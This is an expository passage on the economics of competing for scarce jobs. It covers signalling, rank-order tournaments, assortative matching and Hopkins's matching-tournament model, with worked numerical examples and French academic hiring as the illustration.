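# Competing for Scarce Jobs: Matching Tournaments, Signalling and Arms Races in Hiring

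## Ability, signals and ranked jobs

Labour economists and game theorists study competition for scarce jobs in markets where some jobs are better than others, the good ones are few, and employers cannot directly observe how able an applicant is. Applicants compete through demanding activities that employers can observe, such as earning degrees, sitting tests and polishing applications. Economists call such an action a signal when employers infer hidden ability from it. If an applicant's rank in signals decides which job she gets, the contest is a matching tournament. Most of the research is about how much money and effort applicants put into competing, and whether this benefits anyone else.

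French universities hold a contest of this sort every year for the post of *maître de conférences*, the first permanent rung of an academic career. *La campagne de recrutement et d'affectation des maîtres de conférences* (Le Gendre, 2025) reports 8,110 candidates and 49,141 valid applications for the 1,567 posts advertised in the 2023 round, or about five candidates and 31 applications per post. Eighteen per cent of candidates succeeded overall, and 13 per cent in the humanities.

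Most of these people have been preparing for years. They need a doctorate and, with some exceptions, a national certificate called the *qualification*. A national council reviews applications for the certificate, and in 2024 it approved 65 per cent of those for *maître de conférences*, according to the DGRH (2025), the human-resources directorate of the French higher-education ministry. The DGRH's *Trajectoire professionnelle des enseignants-chercheurs recrutés en 2024* (2026) gives an average hiring age of 35.

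Universities then rank the candidates for each post. Université de Limoges' *Recrutement MCF* (2026), for instance, lists the candidates for one post as first, second and third. Candidates also rank the posts. In 2024 they had a week in June to state their preferences before the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur published the results. Of the 198 junior and senior posts that stayed empty in 2023, 53 did so because nobody applied or the candidates preferred another post.

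Pay plays little part in this competition. Université de Lorraine's *Grille indiciaire des Maîtres de conférences* (2025) gives the salary scale as a series of steps, starting with one year at 479 index points, then two years and ten months at 536, and so on up. The scale does not depend on how much a university wanted the person.

An economist modelling a contest like this one has to explain why a committee can learn anything from a dossier, how hard people will work when only their rank counts, and which candidate ends up at which university. By 1981 economists had answered each question, but in separate models that mostly did not address the other two.

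### Why a degree can reveal ability

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) starts from the fact that an employer usually learns what a worker can do only some time after hiring her. Before that, the employer sees attributes she cannot change, such as her age, and attributes she can change by spending time and money, such as her education. Spence called only the second kind "signals".

His example has two groups of workers. Those in the first produce 1 and those in the second produce 2, and education adds nothing to either figure. An amount x of education costs a worker in the first group x. It costs a worker in the second group, who finds studying easier, only x/2. (The cost includes effort and time as well as fees.)

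Suppose employers believe that workers with at least t units of education produce 2 and the rest produce 1, and pay them accordingly. Everyone then chooses either zero or t, because pay rises only at t. A less able worker earns 1 without studying and keeps 2 − t if she studies, so she doesn't study when t is more than 1. An abler worker keeps 2 − t/2 if she studies, so she studies when t is less than 2. For any t between 1 and 2, only the abler workers study, and employers' experience with their recruits confirms their beliefs. This is a separating equilibrium, in which each ability level sends a different signal, so signals reveal ability.

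A signal can separate people by ability only if it costs the more able less. If education cost both groups x, the less able would stay out only when t was above 1 and the able would study only when t was below 1, and no threshold meets both conditions. Spence pointed out that this cost difference is not sufficient. If education came only in amounts of 1 or 3 units, 1 unit would be too little to deter the less able and 3 units would be more than the able would find worthwhile.

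The threshold is largely arbitrary. Employers sort workers equally well at t = 1.1 and t = 1.9, but an able worker keeps 1.45 at the lower threshold and only 1.05 at the higher one. Two visibly different groups with the same mix of abilities (Spence used men and women) can settle at different thresholds and stay there. Signalling can also leave all workers worse off. If half the workers are able and nobody can signal, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5, which is more than any worker keeps under a separating threshold. But if only a fifth are able, the average is 1.2, and an able worker is better off signalling at t = 1.1.

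Separation is not guaranteed. In a pooling equilibrium, workers of different abilities send the same signal, so employers learn nothing from it. Everyone might skip education and earn the average wage, because the amount that would impress employers is not worth getting. Or everyone might get the same amount, because employers assume that anyone without it has low ability. If half the workers have high ability, any universal requirement up to half a unit can persist this way, since meeting it is each worker's best choice given what employers believe.

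### Beliefs about things nobody has seen

A game has incomplete information when some player does not know something about another player that affects the payoffs. Here each applicant knows her own ability, and employers know only how common each ability is. The standard solution is a Bayesian equilibrium, in which every player does the best she can on average, given her beliefs about the hidden facts and the other players' strategies. The version used for signalling, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, also requires players to do the best they can given their beliefs after every possible move, and to update those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

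Bayes' rule does not apply to an action that nobody takes, and this causes much of the trouble with pooling. In *Signalling*, a textbook chapter, Rasmusen (2005) describes workers who produce either 2 or 5.5, in equal numbers, and who can take one unit of education or none. Education costs 8 divided by the worker's ability, so 4 for the less able and about 1.45 for the able. In a separating equilibrium, only the able workers study. An able worker keeps 4.05 by studying and would get 2 otherwise, while a less able worker gets 2 without studying and would keep only 1.5 by studying. The model also has a pooling equilibrium in which nobody studies and everyone earns 3.75, because employers believe that a worker who did get a degree would be no better than average.

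Rasmusen, borrowing a test from Cho and Kreps, argued that this belief is unreasonable. A less able worker gets 3.75 without studying, and if she studied she would keep at most 1.5, even if the degree convinced employers that she was able. So only an able worker could have a reason to study. Once employers see this, they will pay 5.5 to a worker with a degree. The able worker will then get one and keep 4.05, so pooling is no longer an equilibrium.

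The argument holds only if the degree costs less able workers enough to deter them. Rasmusen also tried abilities of 2 and 12 with the same cost formula. A less able worker would then gain by spending 4 to pass for someone who earns 12, so one unit of education no longer separates the more able from the less able.

### What Spence's wages ignore

Go back to Spence's separating case and change the supply of able workers. Let them be a fifth of the population, then four fifths. The wages are 1 and 2 both times, and the range of possible thresholds is the same as well. Spence said so himself: the proportions "have no effect" on the equilibrium. He added that this depends on his assumption that a worker's output does not change with the number of people hired. (Under pooling the wage does move, from 1.2 to 1.8, but only because the average worker has got better.)

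In Spence's model, employers are all alike and every worker gets a job at the wage that her education commands. She has to reach a certain level of education, and it makes no difference to her how many others reach it too. Hopkins (2012), in *Job Market Signaling of Relative Position, or Becker Married to Spence*, thought this odd, and it is hard to disagree. Economics departments that answered a survey by the American Economic Association (2025) expected to make an average of 0.52 hires each in 2025–26, after 0.69 the year before and 0.81 the year before that. A new PhD in economics would surely expect this drop to matter to her, but Spence's model cannot represent it.

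### Pay by rank

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, studied contracts in which a worker's pay depends only on whether she produces more than a rival. Two workers compete, and each one's output is her effort e plus a random element that neither controls. The worker with the higher output receives W₁ and the other receives W₂, regardless of the margin. Each worker knows the prizes when she chooses her effort, but chooses before the random element is known.

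An extra bit of effort costs the worker something, and it buys her a slightly better chance of taking the higher prize instead of the lower. She goes on adding effort until the two balance. When the contestants have the same costs they choose the same effort, and the condition is

C′(e) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

where C′(e) is the cost of one more unit of effort. The term g(0) is the probability density, at zero, of the difference between the two workers' luck. Roughly, it measures how likely a dead heat is, and so how often a little more effort would tip the result.

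As an invented example, suppose each worker's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 10. Then g(0) is about 0.028, so one more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points. If the prizes are 100 and 60, that is worth about 1.13, and the workers raise their effort until the burden of another unit equals that gain. Prizes of 140 and 100 produce the same effort, since only the gap between them matters. Doubling the standard deviation halves the incentive, because effort then has less effect on who wins. Lazear and Rosen found that if luck plays too small a part, there may be no pair of effort levels that both contestants would keep to.

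Since both workers try equally hard, each wins half the time, just as if neither had tried. The effort is not wasted in Lazear and Rosen's setting, because it produces output that the firm sells. They showed that when firms compete for workers who do not mind risk, the gap between prizes settles at a level that leads to efficient effort, as piece rates would. They used the theory to explain why a vice-president's salary might triple on the day she becomes president, even though her skills have not tripled. The chance of winning the higher salary gives all the vice-presidents a reason to work hard.

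This theory also has limits as an account of hiring. It describes a contest inside a firm, which sets the prizes to get the effort it wants, whereas no one sets the gap between the best university post in France and the tenth best. And in the basic model the contestants are all equally able, so the result shows only who was lucky.

Lazear and Rosen considered workers of different ability. If ability is hidden, less able workers prefer to enter the contests meant for more able workers, where the rewards are higher at any level of effort. Mixing the two types then distorts almost everyone's effort. Lazear and Rosen concluded that contests "naturally require credentials" and other markers to keep the types apart. This brings back Spence's problem of how a credential comes to indicate ability.

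### Who works where

Neither theory explains much about why it matters which worker gets which job. Gary Becker explained this for marriage, in a theory that applies to hiring with little change. In *A Theory of Marriage*, Becker (1973) treated men and women as two groups whose members differ in quality and pair off, each looking for the best partner they can get. The mathematics came from the theory of optimal assignments, which *Gary Becker's Contribution to the Economics of Matching and Marriage* traces to Koopmans and Beckmann in 1957 and to Shapley and Shubik in 1971.

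Suppose two workers have ability 1 and 2, two firms have quality 1 and 2, and a match produces ability times quality. If the better worker joins the better firm, the two matches produce 4 and 1, for a total of 5. If the better worker joins the other firm, each match produces 2, for a total of 4. Replacing the weaker worker with the better one adds 2 to output at the better firm but only 1 at the other. Ability and quality are therefore complements, meaning that raising both adds more to output than the sum of raising each separately. Becker showed that total output is then highest when the best worker goes to the best job, the second best to the second best, and so on, which economists call assortative matching. He noted that John Hicks had asserted in 1948, without proof, that abler workers go to abler firms.

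Whether the market reaches that outcome depends on how pay works. The payoffs below come from a small table in *A Theory of Marriage* (Becker, 1974), the book chapter that includes the earlier article, with workers and firms in place of husbands and wives.

| Output of the match | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Worker 2 | 9 | 7 |

Worker 2 is the better worker at either firm, and firm 1 is the better firm for either worker. But total output is higher when worker 1 is at firm 1 and worker 2 is at firm 2 (8 + 7 = 15) than when they swap (9 + 4 = 13). Worker quality and firm quality are substitutes in this example, so the better worker raises output more at the weaker firm.

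Under flexible pay, worker and firm bargain freely over what the match produces, and the market reaches the total output of 15. In Becker's solution, worker 1 in effect underbids the better worker for the better job, accepting 3 at firm 1 and leaving the firm 5. Worker 2 takes 5 at firm 2, which keeps 2. Worker 2 and firm 1 then receive 10 in total but could produce only 9 together, so they have no reason to pair up.

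Now suppose each firm pays a fixed wage, whoever it hires. Firm 1 pays 4 and firm 2 pays 2. Firm 1 keeps 5 with worker 2 and 4 with worker 1, so it prefers worker 2, who wants the higher wage. They match, leaving worker 1 with firm 2, and total output is 13. Worker 1 would accept a lower wage to stay at firm 1, but fixed pay prevents her from offering this. Fixed pay therefore sends the best worker to the best job even where this lowers output, while flexible pay does so reliably only when worker ability and job quality are complements. The literature calls the fixed-pay case non-transferable utility and the flexible-pay case transferable utility.

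Hopkins gave American hospitals as an example of fixed pay, since they set medical residents' wages before they know which residents they will get. He also observed that within most European countries, all universities pay new academics the same starting salary, as the French pay scale suggests.

In Becker's theory of marriage, men and women know exactly what every possible match would produce, and their qualities are fixed before they enter the market. Nobody has a reason to study for years to prove their ability. In Hopkins's matching tournament, workers know their own ability but employers don't, so workers invest in a visible signal before they compete for jobs of different quality.

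## The matching tournament with fixed pay

Hopkins models a very large number of workers and an equal number of firms, each with one job. Workers differ in hidden ability, z, and firms differ in visible quality, s, such as prestige or equipment. Everyone knows how common each level of ability and quality is. G(z) is the share of workers with ability below z, and H(s) is the share of firms with quality below s, so a worker with G(z) = 0.9 is more able than 90 per cent of the others.

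Each worker chooses a signal x, such as an amount of education, before the market opens. Workers and firms then pair off, with firms judging workers only by their signals. Firms make no decisions before this matching, so they could be replaced by cash prizes awarded in order of performance, as in a sports tournament.

A worker's payoff is

U = b(z, s, x) − c(z, x)

where b is the benefit she gets from the job and c is the cost of her signal. A better job brings a larger benefit. A higher signal costs more, but each extra unit costs an abler worker less, as in Spence's model.

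Fixed pay enters the model through b. In one version, every job pays the same wage and workers also value prestige, so b is the wage plus s. This version roughly fits the French contest. In another, the worker receives a fixed share of the match's output. In both, a worker cannot win a better job by offering to work for less than a rival.

Firms earn more from abler workers, so they all prefer the ablest. Hopkins also assumed that all workers rank the jobs in the same order. Real candidates often disagree, if only because they live in different places, so the model fits best where most of them rank jobs alike.

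### Who gets which job

Hopkins worked backwards from the hiring stage. Suppose for now that more able workers always send higher signals. Then a worker has the same rank in signals as in ability, so a firm that wants the most able worker it can get will want the one with the highest signal.

A matching is stable if no worker and firm would both prefer each other to their current partners. Only assortative matching is stable here, as in the earlier example of two firms with fixed wages. If the third-best firm hired the worker with the fifth-highest signal, at least two workers with higher signals would be at worse firms. Either of them would rather work for the third-best firm, and it would rather hire either of them.

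A worker therefore gets the job whose rank among jobs equals her own rank among workers, so that H(s) = G(z). Solving for s gives the matching function

S(z) = H⁻¹(G(z))

where H⁻¹ converts a rank back into a firm quality. A worker who is abler than 80 per cent of the others gets a job that is better than 80 per cent of the others. Her absolute ability matters only through her rank.

The slope S′(z) is the rate at which job quality rises with ability. It equals g(z)/h(S(z)), where g is the density of workers by ability and h is the density of firms by job quality. The slope is steeper where many workers have nearly the same ability, because a small improvement then moves a worker past many others. It is also steeper where few jobs are of similar quality, because moving up a few ranks then brings a noticeably better job.

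### How much to signal

Workers choose their signals knowing how the hiring stage will go. Suppose that each ability z sends the signal x(z). A worker of ability z could instead send the signal that belongs to some other ability, ẑ. Employers would then take her for ẑ and she would get the job S(ẑ), so her payoff would be

b(z, S(ẑ), x(ẑ)) − c(z, x(ẑ))

Imitating someone else changes her job and her signal, but she still pays her own cost of signalling.

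The signals x(z) form an equilibrium only if no worker gains by imitating anyone, so the payoff must be highest at ẑ = z. At that point a slightly higher ẑ brings no gain and no loss:

bₛ S′(z) + (bₓ − cₓ) x′(z) = 0

Here bₛ is what a slightly better job is worth to her, cₓ is the cost of a little more signal, and bₓ is whatever the extra signal is worth to her apart from the job it gets her. Rearranging gives

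x′(z) = bₛ S′(z) / (cₓ − bₓ)

This differential equation determines how steeply the signal rises at each level of ability. The numerator is the value of being taken for someone slightly more able, and the denominator is the net cost of a unit of signal.

Suppose a worker could get a job worth 0.02 more to her by passing for someone 0.01 abler, and each unit of signal has a net cost to her of 4. People 0.01 abler than she is must then send 0.005 units more than she does. If they sent only 0.004 more, she would imitate them, because doing so would cost her 0.016 and gain her 0.02.

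Determining the signals requires a starting point as well as a slope. In any separating equilibrium, the worker with the lowest ability, z₀, gets the worst job. Employers cannot believe her ability is lower than it is, so signalling less would not get her a worse job. She therefore chooses the signal she would choose if her job were already settled. Hopkins wrote this privately optimal amount as N(z), so the boundary condition is x(z₀) = N(z₀).

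If signalling brings workers nothing except a better job, N is zero and the least able worker does not signal. If education also raises her pay directly, because she receives a share of what she produces, she gets education up to the point where another unit would cost her as much as it adds to her pay. Signals then rise very steeply just above z₀, because near N(z₀) the extra pay from a little more education almost covers its cost.

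Hopkins proves in Proposition 1 that the differential equation has exactly one solution with this starting point. This solution and assortative matching together form the only separating equilibrium in which all workers follow the same rule. The proof shows that the model meets the conditions of George Mailath's 1987 theorems on signalling with a continuous range of abilities.

Luck plays no part in this contest, unlike in Lazear and Rosen's, because there are so many workers that each one knows exactly how her signal will rank.

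### A worked example

Suppose ability z and job quality s are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that G(z) = z and H(s) = s. A job's benefit to the worker equals its quality s, and a signal of x costs x²/(2z). The signal has no direct use to the worker.

A worker of ability z has rank z, so she gets a job of quality z. That makes S(z) = z and S′(z) = 1. A slightly better job is worth bₛ = 1 per unit of quality, bₓ is zero, and another unit of signal costs cₓ = x/z. The equation becomes

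x′ = z/x

or x x′ = z. Integrating gives x² = z² plus a constant. The least able worker does not signal, so the constant is zero and

x(z) = z

Each worker's signal equals her ability, z. The signal costs her z²/(2z) = z/2 and gets her a job worth z, so she spends half the job's value on getting it.

The equation ruled out only small changes in ẑ, so large ones still need checking. If a worker of ability z sends the signal of ability ẑ, she gets ẑ − ẑ²/(2z), which is the same as

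z/2 − (ẑ − z)²/(2z)

The term on the right is a penalty that grows with the square of her distance from her own place. Signals above 1 are pointless, since a signal of 1 already gets the best job. The table shows three workers' payoffs from four possible signals.

| Worker's ability | Signal 0.2 | Signal 0.5 | Signal 0.8 | Signal 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.13 | −0.80 | −1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
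| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Each worker does best with the signal that matches her ability. A worker of ability 0.2 could get the best job in the market, worth 1 to her, but the signal for it would cost her 2.5. A worker of ability 0.8 would lose very little by sending that signal, and she holds back only because it costs her more than it costs the ablest worker.

A worker would still spend z/2 if the cost of a signal x were x/z instead of depending on x². The worker would then send a signal of z²/2. Frankel and Kartik (2026) use this linear version in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* as the textbook illustration of a more general formula for waste.

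Ability zero is a limiting case in which the cost formula divides by zero and any positive signal has infinite cost. A worker with no ability therefore sends nothing and gets a job worth nothing, so the share of her benefit that signalling uses up is 0/0, which is undefined. The results change little if ability and job quality both start at 0.01 instead. The least able worker then sends nothing and keeps the whole 0.01, and everyone else sends √(z² − 0.0001), which is 0.4999 for a worker of ability 0.5.

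### Why the workers lose

Proposition 1 also compares the equilibrium with a market in which a planner assigns the same matches. Each worker would still get the job S(z), but she would choose N(z), the signal that suits her best given that job. In the tournament, every worker above the lowest ability sends more than N(z). She gets the same job either way, so the extra signalling makes her worse off. In the worked example, N(z) is zero, and a worker's payoff would be z under the planner instead of z/2 in the tournament.

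No worker can escape this by cutting back alone. If she sent only N(z), employers would take her for somebody less able and give her job to someone else. She has to stay ahead of the workers just below her in ability. *Incorporating Concern for Relative Wealth into Economic Models* (Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite, 1995) makes this point about a similar contest, in which the distortion in people's choices comes from competition from below, and removing the top half of both sides would not change how everyone else behaves.

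The same is true of the worked example. Removing every worker and every job above 0.5 leaves the rest still sending x = z, but removing every worker and every job below 0.5 lowers the signals. The worker of ability 0.5 is now the least able, so she sends nothing, and the others send √(z² − 0.25). A worker of ability 0.6 gets the same job as before, but her signalling cost falls from 0.30 to about 0.09. The ablest worker's cost also falls, from 0.5 to 0.375. She never competed directly with the workers who were removed, but each worker has to outdo those just below her, so their signals had indirectly raised hers.

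All the workers would gain if they could agree to signal less. If everyone in the original example halved her signal, the ranking would not change, so each worker would get the same job and her cost would fall from z/2 to z/8. The agreement would not last, though. A worker of ability 0.5 is supposed to send 0.25, at a cost of 0.0625. If she sent 0.30 instead, her cost would rise to 0.09, but she would get a job worth 0.6 rather than 0.5. Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (1996), in *Class Systems and the Enforcement of Social Norms*, called this kind of competition "essentially a prisoners' dilemma".

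The planner is only a benchmark, because she would have to know the abilities that employers cannot see to assign these matches directly. N(z) is also the best amount of education for workers alone. If education makes them more productive, firms gain too, and the best amount for society might be higher.

### Pooling

The model also has pooling equilibria. As in Spence's model, all workers may choose the same signal because employers would think poorly of anyone who chose a different one. Any matching is then stable, even a random one, because all workers look equally good to employers.

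In the worked example, all workers except the ablest would be better off if nobody signalled and jobs were assigned by lottery. Each worker would get a job worth 0.5 on average without having to signal. In the separating equilibrium her net payoff is z/2, which is less than 0.5 for everyone except the ablest worker, who gets exactly 0.5. The best firms would lose from the lottery, since they would get average workers instead of the best ones.

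But employers' low opinion of anyone who stands out seems hard to justify here. Suppose one worker sends a signal of 0.8, which costs her 0.32/z. She could gain at most 0.5, by moving from an average job to the best one, so the signal is worth sending only if her ability z is above 0.64. An employer who reasons this way, as in the test that Rasmusen borrowed from Cho and Kreps, will conclude that she is better than average, and the best firm will hire her. A worker of ability 1 would then keep 0.68 instead of 0.5, so she would send the signal and the pooling would break down.

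This test does not eliminate every such equilibrium when there are more than two levels of ability. In 1987, Banks and Sobel proposed a stricter test, D1, under which employers attribute an unexpected signal to the type with the most to gain from sending it. According to *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025), D1 leaves only the separating outcome with the least signalling in a standard class of signalling games. Hopkins acknowledged the pooling equilibria but concentrated on the separating one. That seems reasonable if applicants can always do a bit more to stand out, but it assumes that employers draw sensible conclusions from the extra signalling.

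### Saving for a better marriage

The matching tournament began as a theory of marriage and saving. In *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth*, a 1991 working paper published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1992, Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite tried to explain why some countries save much more than others without assuming that their people have different tastes. In their model, parents save partly so that their sons can marry well. Each woman has an endowment that her husband will share, and she accepts the wealthiest man who proposes.

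Their simplest example has two periods, and all the fathers start with the same wealth. The father whose son will marry the least endowed woman saves what he would have saved without the competition. The others save more than they would like, and the better the match, the more they oversave. Any father could copy any other, so in equilibrium they are all equally well off. The extra saving therefore cancels the whole advantage of a better marriage.

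Workers in the worked example keep half of their benefit. An abler worker keeps some of hers because less able workers find her signal harder to produce than she does. If the workers were identical, any of them could copy another's signal, and the competition would use up the entire prize.

In the savings model, women can see a man's wealth and want it for its own sake, so a costly contest can arise without any hidden ability. The 1995 article added hidden information. In one version of its model, men cannot see how wealthy a woman is, but they can see how much of her wealth she destroys, for instance by buying expensive shoes. A richer woman gives up less by destroying a given amount, so destroying wealth works as a signal of how rich she is.

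In an example from the article that can be solved exactly, the richest woman destroys 43 per cent of her wealth if she is about 2.7 times as wealthy as the poorest, and 61 per cent if she is only about 1.1 times as wealthy. When contestants are nearly equal, it takes little to overtake a rival, so a woman must destroy a larger share of her wealth to stay ahead.

In these models a person's place in the ranking usually serves as her label, and the woman ranked j marries the man ranked j. Hopkins described Cole and colleagues as concentrating on the case in which the two sides have the same distribution. In his own notation this means G = H, and then S(z) = z whatever the distribution is. The differential equation shrinks to

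x′(z) = bₛ / (cₓ − bₓ)

with nothing in it about how many rivals or good jobs there are. If able workers become more common, good jobs become more common to the same extent. This is how Hopkins recovered the standard signalling model, including Spence's result that the supply of able workers has no effect.

His description is slightly unfair to the 1995 article, which does change one side while holding the other fixed. In another of its examples, a woman whose productivity rises works harder. If everyone's productivity rises in proportion, she increases her effort by less, because the women's outputs spread out and an extra unit of output takes her past fewer rivals. That was only one example, whereas Hopkins let G and H be any two smooth distributions, so he could change either one and follow the effect through S to everybody's signal. Hoppe, Moldovanu and Sela, in *The Theory of Assortative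 Matching Based on Costly Signals*, independently studied a similar market with a finite number of people and hidden qualities on both sides.

If able workers become more common in the worked example, so that G(z) = z², while the jobs stay spread evenly between 0 and 1, a worker of ability 0.7 is ahead of 49 per cent of the others instead of 70 per cent. The quality of her job falls from 0.70 to 0.49, although her ability and the available jobs are the same. The slope of S also changes, which changes the signal that she and everyone else must send.

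## More applicants or fewer jobs: how the required signal rises

Two markets can have the same jobs and the same range of abilities, yet one can be tougher because its workers are abler, meaning that a smaller share of them fall below any given ability (stochastic dominance). Hopkins also requires the tougher market to have a lower density of workers at the very bottom of the range. Every worker between the two ends of the range then ranks lower in the tougher market than she would in the easier one, so she gets a worse job. Workers also get worse jobs if ability is distributed identically in both markets but the tougher one has worse jobs to offer.

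In Proposition 4, Hopkins compares the separating equilibria of two such markets under fixed pay. All workers except the least able are worse off in the tough market. He also finds that workers below a certain ability signal less than they would in the easy market, while workers above it signal more. He likens this to a foot race that a very fast runner joins. The slower runners see that a high place is now out of reach and ease off, while those near the front have to run harder.

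### An example with abler rivals

The earlier worked example can serve as the easy market. Ability and job quality are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a signal of x costs x²/(2z) for a worker of ability z. Each worker sends x = z and has z/2 left after the cost of the signal.

In the tough market, let G(z) = z², as in the last variation on that example, so that a worker of ability z gets a job of quality z². The slope of S is then 2z, and the differential equation becomes

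x x′ = z S′(z) = 2z²

With no signal at the bottom, this gives x² = 4z³/3, or

x(z) ≈ 1.155 z^1.5

The signal costs her 2z²/3 out of a job worth z², so she keeps z²/3.

| Ability | Job, easy | Job, tough | Signal, easy | Signal, tough | Payoff, easy | Payoff, tough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
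| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Workers with ability below 0.75 signal less than in the easy market, and those above it signal more. The number of close rivals changes at a lower ability, falling for workers below 0.5 and rising for those above. Workers between 0.5 and 0.75 therefore have more close rivals but still signal less, because they only have to outdo people whose signals have fallen.

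Worse jobs could have produced the same table. If ability stays evenly spread but H(s) = √s, so that half the jobs have quality below 0.25, a worker of ability z again gets a job of quality z². Signals depend on the distributions of ability and job quality only through S, so they are all unchanged.

### Why even the best worker loses

The most able worker has the same job in both markets but still loses a third of her payoff. In this example, a worker's payoff is the average of S over all abilities from zero up to her own. The average of z is z/2 and the average of z² is z²/3. Anything that worsens the jobs of less able people therefore also hurts her. The people just below her now have worse jobs to fall back on and would give up more to get hers, so she has to signal more to deter them.

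Hopkins's proof covers other benefit and cost functions too. Payoffs rise with ability because abler people signal more easily, and this advantage matters more to someone who signals a lot. If a worker were equally well off in both markets, she would have to signal less in the tough one, because her job there is worse. Payoffs would therefore rise more slowly with ability there. So as ability rises, payoffs in the tough market can drop below those in the other market but cannot rise back to meet them. Since the least able worker is equally well off in both, everyone above her does worse in the tough market. The ablest worker gets the best job in either market, so she must be worse off because she signals more in the tough one.

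### What each job now requires

Every job requires a stronger signal in the tough market than in the easy one. A job of quality s required a signal of s in the easy market and requires about 1.155 s^0.75 in the tough one. The required signal rises from 0.50 to 0.69 for the median job and doubles for a job of quality 0.1. Less able people still signal less than they did in the easy market, some of them much less, because they now get worse jobs.

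Hopkins and Kornienko (2010), in *Which Inequality?*, distinguish between following a person of fixed ability, whose rank changes when her rivals change, and following a fixed rank, which an abler person now holds. In their tournament model, raising everybody's endowment raises performance at almost every rank. An employer who compares this year's recruits with those of ten years ago is comparing ranks, and will see higher signals at almost all of them. A worker deciding whether to get another degree is thinking about her own ability, and may reasonably choose to do less.

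The pattern of the able signalling more and the less able less may not hold throughout, because there may be more than one switching point. Hopkins's proof, at least in the January 2010 version of the paper, establishes what happens near the bottom and at the top but leaves the middle open. Suppose the tough market has a density of workers of 0.5 below ability 0.2, 1.4 from there to 0.4, 0.5 from there to 0.8, and 2.1 above that. This distribution still dominates the even spread. But signals are lower than in the easy market up to an ability of 0.30, higher from 0.30 to 0.46, lower again up to 0.91, and higher after that. (Smoothing out the jumps in density would not change the pattern.) With evenly spread jobs, there is only one switch if the ratio of the tough market's density to the easy market's keeps rising with ability, as it does for z².

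The other reason is that the result depends on how the job enters the payoff. In Hopkins's model, a worker's payoff is the benefit of the job minus the cost of the signal. Suppose instead that she divides her endowment z between the signal x and her own consumption, and that her payoff is consumption times job quality, (z − x)s. Hopkins's assumptions rule this case out, because each unit of signal lowers her payoff by more when her job is better. She sends z/2 in the easy market and 2z/3 in the tough one. Everyone signals more in the tough market, including the weakest worker, because a worse job also lowers the value of the consumption she gives up.

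*Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2004) describes this pattern among people who care about their rank in visible spending. In a richer society, almost everyone spends more on status, and people are worse off at each level of income. So the result that stronger competition lowers welfare seems more robust than the result that it discourages less able applicants. Only evidence can settle whether weak applicants give up or try harder when their rivals are stronger.

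### More applicants for one job

A worker in a small market, unlike one in Hopkins's market, has to guess how good her rivals are. Hoppe and colleagues stress that she therefore cannot be sure where she will rank.

Suppose n applicants compete for a single job worth 1. Each knows her own ability and knows that the others' abilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An applicant of ability z beats all the others with probability z^(n−1), if abler people signal more. This probability takes the place of S(z), and with the same signalling cost the equilibrium signal is

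x(z) = √(2(n−1)/n) × z^(n/2)

The required signal is z with two applicants and 1.155 z^1.5 with three. Adding a third applicant for one job therefore has exactly the same effect as moving from the easy market to the tough one.

| Applicants | Signal at ability 0.5 | Signal at ability 1 | Average signal | Winner's average signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
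| 5 | 0.22 | 1.26 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 1.34 | 0.22 | 0.89 |

As the number of applicants grows, the average applicant puts in less effort, but the person who gets the job has put in more. An employer who looks only at the people she hires could easily believe that all applicants are working harder.

The falling average agrees with *Turning Up the Heat* (Fang, Noe and Strack, 2020), which shows that adding contestants always discourages effort when each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last. But its contestants are identical, so it can't show stronger contestants responding differently from the rest, which is the main point of Hopkins's proposition.

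### More workers than jobs

Everyone has had a job so far, however poor, or a chance of one. Hopkins then lets a share μ of the workers go without. Under assortative matching these are the least able, everyone below a cutoff ability z* at which G(z*) = μ. The remaining workers are matched to the jobs in order, so for them

S(z) = H⁻¹((G(z) − μ)/(1 − μ))

Only the ratio of workers to jobs matters, so μ can rise because jobs are cut or because the number of workers grows by the same proportion at every ability while jobs stay fixed.

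Those who expect no job have no reason to signal beyond what they would choose anyway. But the worst job is better than no job, so people just below the cutoff would compete for it if a slightly higher signal were enough to get it. In Proposition 9, Hopkins shows that a jump in the signal at the cutoff prevents this. The lowest signal that gets any job, the entry signal x̂, leaves the worker at the cutoff indifferent between sending it for the worst job and staying unemployed. If x̂ were lower, people below the cutoff would send it too. If it were higher, some people above the cutoff would not send it, and jobs would go unfilled. From x̂ upwards, signals follow the same differential equation as before.

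Suppose ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, jobs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, unemployment is worth 0 and the cost is still x²/(2z). The cutoff ability is then μ itself. The entry signal solves 1 − x̂²/(2μ) = 0, so

x̂ = √(2μ)

and a worker above the cutoff sends

x(z) = √(2μ + (z² − μ²)/(1 − μ))

The table compares a market in which a fifth of the workers go without a job with one in which half do.

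| Ability | Signal, μ = 0.2 | Signal, μ = 0.5 | Payoff, μ = 0.2 | Payoff, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.03 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 1.26 | 1.58 | 1.20 | 0.75 |

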